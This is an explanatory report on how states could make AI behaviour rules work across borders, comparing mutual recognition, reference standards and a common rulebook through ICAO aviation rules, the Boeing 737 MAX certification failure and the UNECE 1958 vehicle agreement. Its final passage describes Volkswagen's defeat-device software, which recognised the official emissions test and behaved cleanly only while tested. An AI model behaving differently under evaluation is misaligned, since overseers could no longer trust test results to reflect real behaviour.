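# Common rules for AI behaviour across borders: mutual recognition, reference standards and a single global rulebook

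## Three ways to make rules work across borders

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) country by country, and their rules for how an AI system may behave increasingly differ. Developers, however, offer the same chatbot or driving software in many countries with only small adjustments. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of international AI protocols alongside national laws, notes that systems sold under sharply different laws share largely similar architectures, data and risks. States faced this problem in aviation, cars and food long before AI, and they have answered it in three main ways. They can write a single rulebook for everyone, accept one another's approvals or rules, or agree on an international standard that each state is free to depart from.

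Suppose a company releases a chatbot in fifty countries. China requires companion chatbots, which simulate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, to issue a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The California Legislature's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires one every three hours, and only for users the operator knows are minors. The company can meet both timing requirements by reminding everyone every two hours.

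Following the strictest rule everywhere settles many differences of this sort, including some that look like conflicts. A company does not break a law by collecting less data than the law permits, although *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that a health algorithm that meets the EU's data rules may violate US state laws permitting wider collection of biometric data. Following the strictest rule does not help when one state requires what another forbids, or when fifty authorities each insist on testing the product themselves. A driving system runs into the testing problem at once, since every authority after the first has to decide whether to trust the earlier clearance or test the system again.

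### Behaviour standards

A behaviour standard sets requirements for what an AI system does or refuses to do. It does not cover how developers build the system, such as which data they may train it on, or how a company manages itself. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) treats ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, as the cornerstone of international AI standards. A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 must show that it evaluates risks and documents its data, but the standard does not specify which requests the company's chatbot must refuse.

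Some behaviour standards are measurable. "The car must stop for a pedestrian" becomes a test once regulators add numbers for the car's speed, the light level and the distance at which a dummy steps out. Two laboratories on different continents that run the test properly should get the same result. Regulators use the term "performance standard" for a requirement that fixes the result and leaves the engineering open. States agree on performance standards more easily than on detailed design rules, provided there is enough commercial interest, according to *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), a study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

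Applying a rule such as "The chatbot must not give serious help with making weapons" takes judgement. Governments might all accept this rule and still disagree about whether a particular answer breaks it. That depends on how much of the information is already in textbooks, how the user framed the request, and where the tester draws the line between explaining chemistry and giving instructions. A milder rule in California also takes judgement. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, an operator must give notice that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human.

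Standards for political speech depend on values. Testers in two countries can agree on what a chatbot wrote about a disputed border while their governments disagree about whether it should have written it. More precise wording does not resolve such disagreements. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021), a chapter on trade law for new technologies, lists morality, religion and privacy among the subjects that are difficult to harmonise.

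### The three arrangements

Under a **single global rulebook**, the same written requirements bind every participating state. States negotiate the text together, and a state that loses the argument has to apply the result or stay outside. A common text does not settle who checks products against it. That could be one world body or fifty national authorities, which may interpret the same sentence differently.

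Under **mutual recognition**, one state accepts products, approvals or test results that another has cleared, without checking them again. The term covers three practices that require very different amounts of trust.

*Recognition of test results* is the most modest of the three. Each state keeps its own rules but accepts tests done in the other. For example, a Canadian laboratory tests a radio against Japan's requirements, and Japan accepts the report. Japan has to trust only that the laboratory is competent and knows the Japanese requirements, whatever it thinks of Canada's own rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 agreements on conformity assessment, the general name for testing, inspection, audit and certification. The most common type was an agreement between two governments that leaves both sides' rules unchanged.

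Under *recognition of approvals to a common rule*, states first adopt the same requirement. An approval from one authority (the granting authority) is then accepted by all the others (the receiving authorities). States do this for cars and their parts through WP.29, the United Nations forum where they negotiate vehicle regulations. Alignment can be one-sided. The EU offers such agreements to neighbouring countries only in sectors where those countries have already brought their rules into line with its own.

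*Recognition of each other's different rules* goes furthest. A product that is lawful to sell in one state may enter the other, even though their rules differ. The justification is equivalence, a finding that the other state's rule achieves the same level of protection by different means. A state can also grant equivalence by itself, product by product, and keep control of the decision. Under mutual recognition of rules, states normally accept each other's products, and exceptions are hard to get. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples for goods, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. The EU has a court to enforce its version. Australia and New Zealand have compatible regulatory systems, similar incomes and a long history of economic integration, and they doubt that many other countries could reproduce those conditions.

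An **international reference standard** is voluntary, but other states expect a state to base its own rules on it and to justify any departure. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's food and health agencies, writes such standards for food. Trade law adds pressure to follow them, since a state may have to defend a departure before the World Trade Organization.

These arrangements are often combined. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a transatlantic network of consumer groups, notes that mutual recognition may be based on harmonised rules, equivalence, or outside criteria such as an international standard.

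### Uniform rules and harm that crosses borders

The case for a single rulebook is strongest where one state's lax rule harms people in another. If a driving system fails to stop in Portugal, it injures people in Portugal, and Portuguese voters can choose which rule to accept. But if a lax rule in Portugal lets a chatbot help someone build a weapon, the attack may happen in Peru, despite Peru's strict rule. A lax state may also attract developers, which gives states competing for the same investment a reason to loosen their rules. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* describes two related technical problems. One compromised device can expose a whole network to intrusion, and two driverless cars that follow different communication standards may crash because they cannot exchange signals.

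The argument is strong for rules on weapons help and weak for rules on pedestrians. This is awkward because states could most easily write the pedestrian rule in common words, while national authorities would be most likely to apply the weapons rule differently. A global rule on weapons help would need shared test questions and a shared way of judging the answers, because otherwise differences in how strictly examiners apply the rule would replace differences in national law as its weak point.

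The main objection to uniform rules is that local values differ. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* argues that AI risks vary between cultures and change over time, so no government can simply copy another's regulations. It also argues that countries that make the technology and countries that only use it have different interests in regulating it. Who writes the rulebook therefore matters a good deal. *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024), a draft discussion paper from the Policy Network on AI, a group within the UN's Internet Governance Forum, notes that international conversations have left out large parts of the world, mostly in the Global South. The objection looks decisive to me against any shared rules on political speech, because a common text would be either nearly empty or one side's opinion. It is much weaker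 for pedestrian safety. People cross the road differently in Lagos and Oslo, which affects how a self-driving car must drive, but they need it to stop in both places.

Differences between rules also let governments learn. It is unclear whether a chatbot should remind users every two hours or every three, or how much good reminders do. While China and California apply different rules, researchers can try to compare the results, which a uniform world rule would prevent. The comparison would be rough, because much else differs between the two places, and it would depend on companies releasing usage data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* goes further and argues that fragmentation is not a failure, because AI's effects will appear where banks, hospitals and city governments use it. That reasoning suits a tool for one sector in one country better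 than it suits a general chatbot that the same company offers to everyone.

### Mutual recognition: cheaper access and the laxest authority

Mutual recognition offers savings while letting each state keep its own regulator. In an invented example, a chatbot developer spends €200,000 to enter each market. Of this, €80,000 covers documenting the system and giving a laboratory secure access to it, and €120,000 covers adjusting the system to that state's rule and testing whether it complies. With no recognition of any kind, entering N markets costs the developer N × (€80,000 + €120,000). The figures below are for fifty markets.

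| Arrangement (invented figures) | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty rules, fifty separate tests | 50 × €200,000 | €10,000,000 |
| Fifty rules, all states accept one laboratory's results | €80,000 + 50 × €120,000 | €6,080,000 |
| Forty states follow a reference standard, ten depart in their own ways, all accept one laboratory's results | €80,000 + 11 × €120,000 | €1,400,000 |
| One common rule, or fifty rules that all states accept as equivalent, with one approval | €80,000 + €120,000 | €200,000 |

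Recognising test results saves about two fifths of the bill in this example, and most of what remains comes from the differences between the rules. I assumed the split between preparation and adjustment. Any other split would give the same ordering, though a larger share for preparation would make recognition of tests look better. A common rule doesn't bring the full saving unless states also accept one another's checks. Otherwise, fifty authorities could each test the same chatbot against the same rule, and the cost would recur if they repeated the tests after every major update.

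Evidence from ordinary goods supports this, though not precisely. Cernat's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* uses EU figures to show that fixed testing costs weigh most on small firms. In 2020 the average small or medium-sized exporter sold less than €1 million abroad, against more than €25 million for the average larger one. The €200,000 in the invented example would take over a fifth of the smaller firm's export sales and under one per cent of the larger firm's. Cernat, who favours more recognition agreements, cites estimates that they raise the value of exports by 15 to 40 per cent. Correia de Brito and colleagues find a positive but often weak effect on trade, because differences between rules cause most of the cost and recognising tests does not remove those differences. They also found little data on how often companies use the agreements.

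Cernat reports that exporters attributed more than 90 per cent of their certification problems to procedure and the rest to difficulty in meeting the technical requirement. This contradicts the OECD study less than it seems to, because the figure leaves out what firms spend on redesigning products for different markets. It covers only problems with certification, the part of the cost that recognition of tests is meant to reduce.

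Critics of mutual recognition say that developers will seek approval from the laxest authority and use it everywhere. The size of this risk depends on what states recognise. When they recognise only test results, the importing state keeps its own rule, and a developer can at most look for a lenient laboratory. When they recognise approvals to a common rule, a developer can look for an authority that interprets the rule leniently. An authority has little room for leniency on stopping distances but a great deal on "serious help". When states recognise each other's different rules, the weakest rule they still accept as equivalent becomes the effective minimum for all of them.

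Correia de Brito and colleagues cite an Australian review that reported concerns about "shopping and hopping" under mutual recognition of occupational licences, where people can qualify in the easiest place and then move. The review still found that the schemes generally worked well, though better for goods than for services. Mutual recognition also needs trust, which is scarce. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* notes that governments may refuse a certificate from a foreign body they do not know, and that the balance between strict checks and tolerable risk is hardest to strike for new technologies. An authority with no settled method for testing a chatbot has little basis for judging whether a foreign authority's method is good enough.

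### Reference standards: flexibility and weak force

A reference standard lets states agree on most of a subject without agreeing on all of it. If forty states adopt a common text on crisis messages for suicidal users and ten write their own, developers face eleven rules instead of fifty. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, values international standards because they often provide a common approach even where laws differ. It also wants governments to refer to these standards in legislation, so that meeting a standard can count as complying with the law.

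That flexibility weakens the standard. The Policy Network on AI observes that non-binding frameworks cost less to implement but are harder to enforce, and that most of those it surveyed remain abstract about how to implement them. Correia de Brito and colleagues note that world standards for products tend to contain several options, which makes them less useful as a common reference, and that many products have no world standard. The International Chamber of Commerce concedes that standard-setting is often slow compared with AI development, and that some participants use the drafting to advance their own policy or trade interests.

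*Position* would keep both laws and open protocols. Laws would set and enforce thresholds, and protocols would make compliance work the same way across countries. This division suits measurable requirements, because a law can set the number and a protocol can describe the test. For rules against chatbots helping people with weapons, the states most likely to depart from a reference standard may be the ones whose compliance other states most need. Requiring those states to explain the departure does not protect the people the chatbot's answer puts at risk.

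## Aviation: the nearest thing to a single global rulebook

International aviation comes closest to having a single global rulebook, although states may depart from it. A Peruvian crew can land a Peruvian aircraft in Portugal without passing a Portuguese exam, because both countries have accepted the same minimum requirements. Those requirements come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created by the 1944 Chicago Convention, which now has 193 member states. ICAO manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on subjects from runway markings to accident investigation, in 19 annexes to the Convention and six further sets of procedures.

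### How ICAO makes a rule

A proposal usually takes about two years to become a rule. Technical panels work on the text, and the ICAO Council, a body of 36 elected states, adopts it. Under Article 90 of the Convention (United Nations, 1948), two thirds of the Council, now 24 states, must vote for a new annex. The text then goes to every member and takes effect after about three months, or longer if the Council allows, unless a majority of members, now 97 of 193, register disapproval.

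A state can therefore be bound by a rule it had no vote on, and silence counts as consent. According to ICAO (2025), the Council adopted an amendment on aerodromes on 7 March 2022, and states had until 18 July to disapprove it. They then had until 3 October to report any differences in their own rules, a month before the amendment applied.

Some of the bargaining happens before the ICAO Council meets. The Council of the EU describes a procedure in which EU states with seats on the ICAO Council take a joint position on new standards. All EU states also act jointly on which differences from the standards to report.

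### Dissent by notification

A state that finds a standard impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO immediately under Article 38 of the Convention. ICAO then informs all the other members. The state needs no permission and judges for itself whether the departure is necessary. This duty covers standards, which ICAO considers necessary for safety or regularity, but states need only try to follow recommended practices. *Implementation of Annex 9* (Thaker, 2018), a presentation by an ICAO officer, described the standards as having "conditional binding force". Panama signed the Convention on the understanding that the annexes were only recommendations.

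A national rule that differs from ICAO's standard can be as safe or safer. HungaroControl (2023), which publishes Hungary's aeronautical information, grades each of the country's differences on ICAO's scale. Grade A means that the national rule is stricter, B that it is different in character or achieves the same result by other means, and C that it is less protective or incomplete.

A government can keep a rule weaker than ICAO's minimum at home, but other countries then do not have to accept the certificates it issues under that rule. Article 33 requires states to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the requirements behind them are at least equal to that minimum. An aircraft that fell short of an airworthiness standard when it was certified must carry a list of the shortcomings, and it needs permission from every state it enters.

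### Audits and compliance

ICAO audits governments, which in turn inspect airlines. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the 2020 edition, and a state's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The world average was about 68.7 per cent at the end of 2024, up from 62.5 per cent ten years earlier, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The score measures a government's capacity to oversee aviation, not how well airlines follow the rules.

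States score higher on writing aviation laws than on resolving the safety problems they find, averaging 78 per cent on basic legislation and 57 per cent on resolution. The second figure had risen by only two points in ten years. Scores also change considerably between audits. Among states with repeat audits, ICAO counted 50 improvements, averaging 21 points, and 39 declines, averaging 15. An old score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a government oversees its airlines today. In *USOAP Insight* (2026), the newsletter of ICAO's audit programme, the programme's new head sees a need to explore time limits on old results. Six states have never had an audit.

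The record of filed differences is harder to interpret, because a state that has filed no difference from a standard may comply with it, or its officials may never have compared the standard with national rules. By 2024, 188 states had notified differences through ICAO's electronic system. The audit report found that only a little over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective process for identifying and notifying differences, and that 80 per cent had difficulty identifying and publishing the significant ones in the manual that foreign operators consult. Only 43 per cent used the electronic system between 2022 and 2024.

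ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, a 2013 Council paper, listed reasons for this. Authorities lacked procedures and trained staff, amendments came faster than they could process them, and officials found performance-based standards harder to interpret. If civil aviation authorities struggle to say whether their rules match a performance standard for airports, AI regulators would struggle more with a chatbot standard that depends on words like "serious help".

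ICAO cannot ground airlines, so enforcement falls to states with large markets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for AI that borrows from aviation, describes this arrangement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges whether another country's oversight meets ICAO standards, and can bar that country's airlines if the oversight falls short. China and the EU have related policies. Countries also make their own safety decisions within the common framework. In 2015, for example, Britain stopped flights to Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian charter flight from there crashed in Sinai.

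### The Boeing 737 MAX

Recognition under Article 33 depends on the granting authority's requirements, not on how well the authority applied them to a particular aircraft. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the system failed in how the authority applied its requirements.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, accepted it later that month under an agreement that lets each side rely on much of the other's work. Other authorities also relied heavily on the American findings when they cleared the MAX for their own airlines.

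The problem was how one piece of software behaved. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, it pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with the usual switches, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. During development it had also raised the maximum tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA certification engineers later told the US transport department's inspector general that they had not known about the change.

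A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China and Indonesia stopped MAX flights the next day, while the FAA told foreign authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. The EU, Britain, Australia and Singapore followed on 12 March. Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours before the United States did.

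| Authority | Stopped MAX flights | Cleared the aircraft to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| EU | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| Britain | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 18 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

For two days, much of the world refused aircraft whose American certificates were still valid. Article 33 may not have allowed this, since nobody had shown that the FAA's written requirements were below ICAO's minimum. Governments relied on their control over their own airspace and airlines, and the FAA's order of 13 March made the legal question moot.

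The return took longer because several authorities no longer relied on the FAA's approval of the repair. EASA insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself and reviewed the flight controls more widely than the changes required. Canadian and European pilots flew their own tests in August and September 2020. These authorities eventually accepted the same basic repair as the FAA. The new software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Canada and the EU added a procedure that lets crews silence a false stall warning, and the EU temporarily ruled out certain high-precision approaches. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

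The foreign reviews put pressure on Boeing and the FAA while the repair was still under way, so reaching nearly the same answer in the end does not show that they were redundant. They also gave passengers outside the United States a reason to trust the aircraft that did not depend on the FAA, which had made the original mistake.

Afterwards EASA kept its agreement with the FAA but itself examined more of the safety-critical parts of American designs. In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers and required them to disclose safety-critical systems of this kind. The next month Boeing delayed its next large aircraft, the 777X, citing its updated assessment of certification requirements around the world as one reason. The Chicago Convention did not change, and authorities still accept most American findings, but they check more of those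 on safety-critical parts.

### A proposal to certify countries for AI

Trager and colleagues want to use the same structure for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, and national regulators would oversee companies. To qualify, a country would have to write minimum international standards into law and show that its regulator could enforce them. They suggest, for example, that countries license large data centres, the development of models above a threshold of computing power, and the firms that train those models. Most of these standards concern who may build and run AI systems. Assessing a model's risks before release would come closest to a standard for how AI behaves.

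Participating states would enforce the standards through trade. They would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The proposal draws on shipping, where ports can detain ships from states that fall short of international standards, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. In a stronger version, a country would have to adopt the trade restrictions itself to get its certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort that each government would rather leave to others, but here the penalty would apply unless governments made the effort to remove it. Trager and colleagues concede that this version could collapse if one major market left.

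ICAO's experience gives some support to the idea of certifying countries. Audits and the threat of losing market access have given governments a reason to improve their oversight, and the average audit score has risen. Certifying countries rather than laboratories would also keep foreign inspectors out of AI laboratories, which matters to states that worry about industrial secrets. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024), a presentation by one of the co-authors, raises the worry of a regulatory race to the bottom, which a common minimum would limit.

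Other parts of the model transfer badly. Officials can meet an aircraft when it lands, but people can reach a chatbot through the internet or copy a model's files, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods. Developers may also replace an AI product several times in the two years it takes to write a standard. Finally, the scheme depends on states first agreeing on minimum standards for AI, whereas ICAO's members already agree on most of what makes a flight safe.

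The powerful states also want different things from AI. Trager and colleagues contrast this with aviation and nuclear power, where the major powers' interests largely coincide, and they are unsure whether the new organisation should belong to the UN. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue that competition between states, disagreement over priorities and the poor condition of existing international bodies stand in the way of ambitious new AI institutions. They would rather strengthen the loose set of institutions that already exist. That may well be more realistic in the short run, but it would leave states without the market penalty that makes the certification proposal attractive. To deal with the rivalry, Trager and colleagues propose starting with a small group of willing states and letting others join.

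The MAX exposes a different weakness. In 2017 the United States would have passed any sensible audit of countries, and it still approved dangerous software. A country's certificate shows that its regulator is generally competent, but is little evidence that the regulator understood a particular model. In 2019 foreign authorities limited the damage because they could refuse one product from a country they otherwise trusted. An AI scheme would need to protect that power explicitly. Trager and colleagues describe an existing system for electrical equipment that forbids countries to repeat one another's tests. Such a rule saves money, but in the MAX case it would have prevented the European and Canadian test flights.

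Foreign authorities could test a chatbot from their own offices, whereas with the MAX they had to wait for the manufacturer to lend them an aircraft. But they would have less warning of a fault. Two similar MAX crashes within five months pointed to a common cause, while a model that gives dangerous help to a few users may leave no public trace. Few governments have the staff to look for such failures. Trager and colleagues propose that the new organisation offer to monitor firms for states that want this, which would help smaller countries. But if those countries relied on its findings as completely as they once relied on the FAA's, a mistake by its testers would affect all of them at once.

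## The 1958 vehicle agreement: common rules and approvals accepted everywhere

A country that applies a UN vehicle rule must accept cars and parts that other countries have approved under that rule, without testing them again. If the Dutch authority approves a headlamp, Japan must allow its sale, as long as both countries apply the UN rule for that type of headlamp. By contrast, European and Canadian authorities insisted on testing Boeing's repair themselves after the MAX crashes.

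This duty comes from an agreement concluded in Geneva in 1958, originally to ease trade in vehicles within Europe. In late 2025 the United Nations listed 60 parties, including the EU, Japan, Russia, Australia and South Africa, but not the United States, Canada, China or India. Cambodia and Mongolia joined in 2026. Mongolia took on all 184 UN Regulations then in force, on subjects from tyres and brakes to software that steers.

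### WP.29

Governments negotiate these rules in WP.29, formally the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. The short name dates from when it was an ordinary working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The forum meets three times a year. Six specialist working parties prepare the texts, and each meets twice a year. They cover lighting, noise and tyres, pollution, crash protection, general safety, and automated and connected vehicles.

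Any UN member can take part, including states that have not joined the 1958 Agreement, though only parties vote on its rules. Trade associations and other private organisations attend as advisers. According to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), they contribute technical data, sometimes pay for tests, and have at times drafted proposals. Carmakers know more than governments about how their products perform, so the working parties would struggle without them. This also gives firms considerable influence over the wording of rules they must obey.

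WP.29 also administers a 1998 agreement, to which the United States, Canada, China and India do belong. Its members write common texts but need not accept one another's approvals.

### From draft to law

UN Regulation 171 passed through the whole procedure without opposition. According to *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* (2024), a notice from CCAM, a European partnership on automated transport, it covers driver control assistance systems. This software steers and controls speed for sustained periods, but it does not take over the whole driving task, and the driver remains responsible.

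A proposal for a new rule goes first to a coordinating committee. WP.29 then assigns it to a working party, in this case the one for automated vehicles, which has to weigh the available technology and the costs and benefits of different levels of strictness. Under the treaty's current version, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Council Decision* (2015), a regulation should set performance requirements wherever appropriate and must describe the tests. All the governments at WP.29 discuss the finished draft, and a committee of parties to the 1958 Agreement votes on it. A new rule needs four fifths of the votes cast.

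The committee voted on Regulation 171 in March 2024, and all 38 parties present were in favour, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. On 22 March the UN Secretary-General sent the text to every party, which started a six-month period for objections. Objections from more than a fifth of all parties would have blocked the regulation for everyone, while fewer would have kept it out of only the objectors' own countries. No party opted out, according to the notification the United Nations (2024) sent to governments, and the regulation entered into force for all parties on 22 September 2024.

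A state can therefore opt out of a new rule by sending a letter. Unlike a state that departs from an ICAO standard, it need not claim that the departure is necessary. New parties can also choose which existing regulations to accept. Japan accepted five when it joined in 1998. Uzbekistan declined eleven in 2025, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, and Viet Nam joined in 2023 without accepting any. A state that applies a regulation can stop doing so with a year's notice. The approvals it has issued stay valid, and it must keep supervising production of the approved products.

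States that object have less freedom over amendments. Only states that apply the regulation vote on them, again with a four-fifths threshold and a six-month wait. An amendment that passes binds all these states, including any that objected, and a state can avoid it only by leaving the whole regulation. This matters more for software than for headlamps because software rules change quickly. An amendment to Regulation 171 became binding in September 2025, and the committee adopted another series of amendments in June 2026, together with a new regulation on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

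### Why a rule needs four fifths

The EU's representative can cast the votes of all its member states, and governments settle the EU position beforehand. On 5 March 2026 the Council of the EU decided to support every text on a list for the WP.29 session that opened five days later. The EU's representatives could agree to minor technical changes without another Council decision.

Until 2017 a rule needed only two thirds of the votes. Suppose that 40 parties vote, including all 27 EU members.

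| Threshold | Votes needed out of 40 | Can the EU's 27 pass a rule alone? | Votes needed to block | Can the other 13 block a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 27 | Yes | 14 | No |
| Four fifths | 32 | No | 9 | Yes |

Two thirds of 40 votes is 26.7, so under the old threshold the EU's 27 votes would be enough to pass a rule alone. The new threshold of four fifths requires 32 votes, so the EU needs five more from the other 13 parties. The EU can block a text under either threshold. The change also lets any nine of the other parties block a text, which all 13 together could not do under the old threshold.

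In November 2014, Japan presented a proposal on behalf of Australia, Malaysia, Russia and itself to raise the majority needed to adopt UN Regulations from two thirds to four fifths. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to increase the majority threshold for adoption of UN Regulation texts* (2014) notes that the EU could reach two thirds alone. India, which was considering whether to join, would have preferred consensus and wanted each state to decide whether to accept newer versions of a regulation.

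The EU agreed to give up some of its power to attract new members. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of Revision 3* (2015), the European Commission expected a higher threshold to make India, China, Brazil and the South-East Asian countries much more likely to join. The Philippines, Viet Nam and Cambodia have since joined, but China, India and Brazil had not by late 2025. The threshold may have mattered less to newcomers than the Commission hoped, since a state can join and decline every regulation, as Viet Nam did.

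The four-fifths majority also protects the other parties only if enough of them attend. A GlobalAutoRegs record shows 31 votes on a 2023 amendment to Regulation 109, a tyre rule. Twenty-five were enough to pass it, so the EU could have done so alone, as it could in any vote with 33 parties or fewer. The six-month objection period better protects states that cannot send a delegation to Geneva, because the one-fifth share needed to block a rule is of all parties, not just those that attended. With 62 parties, the number in March 2026, 13 objections would stop a new rule.

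Open disagreement at the vote seems rare. When the committee adopted a rule on fire suppression in 2026, Japan abstained and the other 34 parties present voted in favour (GlobalAutoRegs, *Engine fire suppression*, 2026). Delegates probably settle most disputes in the working parties, where a draft can still change.

### Accepting another state's approval

A carmaker applies to one authority for each type of product. That authority, or a laboratory it has designated, tests the variant likely to perform worst. The authority also checks that the factory can keep producing to the same standard, and must normally review the factory's controls at least every three years. The approved product carries a mark with the number of the country that approved it, such as E1 for Germany or E4 for the Netherlands.

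Article 3 obliges every state that applies the regulation to accept the approval "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". A state can keep a different national rule, but only as an alternative that makers may choose. OICA's *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide from the world association of carmakers, explains that a state may accept cars that meet other requirements, or set no requirements at all, but may not insist on requirements that differ from the UN Regulation it applies.

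A UN Regulation limits how strict a state can be with foreign products. A government that wanted driver-assistance software to warn inattentive drivers sooner than Regulation 171 requires could not demand this of cars approved under it. It would have to win four fifths of the votes for an amendment or stop applying the regulation. This is a real drawback for a state with high standards, and it explains why governments that apply a regulation care so much about the level of protection it sets.

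States must accept approvals to the latest version of a regulation, but can refuse approvals to older ones. Until 2018 the system covered only parts and functions such as braking. UN Regulation 0 now lets authorities approve a whole passenger car, but other states have to accept that approval only if it meets the strictest set of requirements. A regulation can also contain special provisions that qualify recognition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Consideration of draft Revision 3 to the 1958 Agreement* (2014), OICA worried that mentioning these provisions in Article 3 would make them look routine.

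States do not always keep to the duty to accept UN approvals. A tyre industry body complained to WP.29 about extra requirements for tyres that already had UN approval. Other trade associations shared its concern but said their own members had not had the problem. WP.29 responded by restating Article 3, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

The treaty makes it harder for carmakers to seek out a lenient authority by setting standards for the testing laboratories, which must be reassessed at least every three years. Some regulations let a manufacturer act as its own laboratory if it has formal accreditation. In March 2026 the committee updated the standards for bodies that audit management systems because, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), UN Regulations increasingly require audits of a manufacturer's processes. Authorities need more trust to recognise these audits than to recognise a braking test.

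### Shared records and common interpretations

An authority that doubts an approval can ask to see the information behind it. WP.29 has also set up a shared database called DETA, to which 23 authorities had uploaded 153,000 approvals by November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. DETA's managers are considering adding test scenarios for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) describes guidance on using DETA to share reports of incidents involving driver-assistance systems. Approval documents show only how a product did in its tests, so other authorities may learn more from incident reports about software that behaves differently on the road.

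Authorities also have to interpret the rules in the same way. Under Schedule 6 of the treaty, an authority that faces a significant question of interpretation must send the others the question and its proposed answer before it grants the approval. They have fourteen days to reply. The authority must take account of their comments, but no single authority has a veto. If the comments leave the matter unresolved, a WP.29 working party takes it up. This procedure suits rules that rarely raise such questions, but a rule against "serious help" with weapons would raise one in almost every chatbot approval.

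When a new technology does not fit a regulation, Schedule 7 allows an authority to grant a provisional approval for its own territory, and other states may choose to accept it. To extend the approval further, the authority sends the committee test results showing that the product is at least as safe and clean as the regulation requires, which is a test of equivalence within a common rulebook. Four fifths of the votes cast by states that apply the regulation must support the exemption, and no more than a fifth of those states may object in the following month.

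Other states must then accept the exempted product unless they have given notice that they disagree. A dissenting state therefore has more freedom than it does with an ordinary approval. If the committee sets a time limit, the limit must be at least three years, and the granting state must propose an amendment that brings the new technology within the regulation. If the committee refuses the exemption, the granting authority may withdraw its provisional approval, but the schedule does not require it to.

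### When an approved product fails

Under Article 4, an authority that finds that approved products fail the regulation or differ from the type that passed the tests informs the authority that granted the approval. The granting authority must have the fault corrected within three months and keep the other parties informed. It may take up to three more months unless a state that applies the regulation objects. If the fault remains after that, it must withdraw the approval, temporarily or permanently. For faults in marking or paperwork, it has six months.

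Other states may ban the sale and use of the product in their territory without waiting for the deadline, after considering the effect on safety, the environment, energy saving or theft prevention. They may keep the ban until the maker corrects the fault, but they can't withdraw the approval. Article 4 does not cover a car that meets every requirement but is still dangerous because of a gap in the requirements. A state with such a car on its roads could seek an amendment, which takes at least six months after the vote to come into force, or give a year's notice that it will stop applying the regulation.

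If two states disagree about the treaty itself and cannot settle the matter by negotiation, either can demand arbitration. If they have not agreed on arbitrators after three months, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one, whose decision binds both. However, states can opt out of arbitration when they join. The EU, Italy, Russia, South Korea and Thailand have done so, so Japan could not force the EU into arbitration. Disputes about what a UN Regulation means, or about a ban on sales, go to WP.29's working parties. They aim for a unanimous reading and propose an amendment if the existing text cannot settle the question.

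These procedures depend on authorities continuing to cooperate. In November 2023 Russia complained that some parties were avoiding production checks on Russian manufacturers for no good reason, which put the manufacturers' approvals at risk (GlobalAutoRegs, *Regarding the creation of obstacles in the implementation of provisions*, 2023). A manufacturer can therefore risk losing its foreign approvals even though nobody has found a fault in its products.

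### The diesel scandal and the Fiat dispute

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The software kept exhaust cleaning fully on during the test and reduced it on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software, which regulators call a defeat device.

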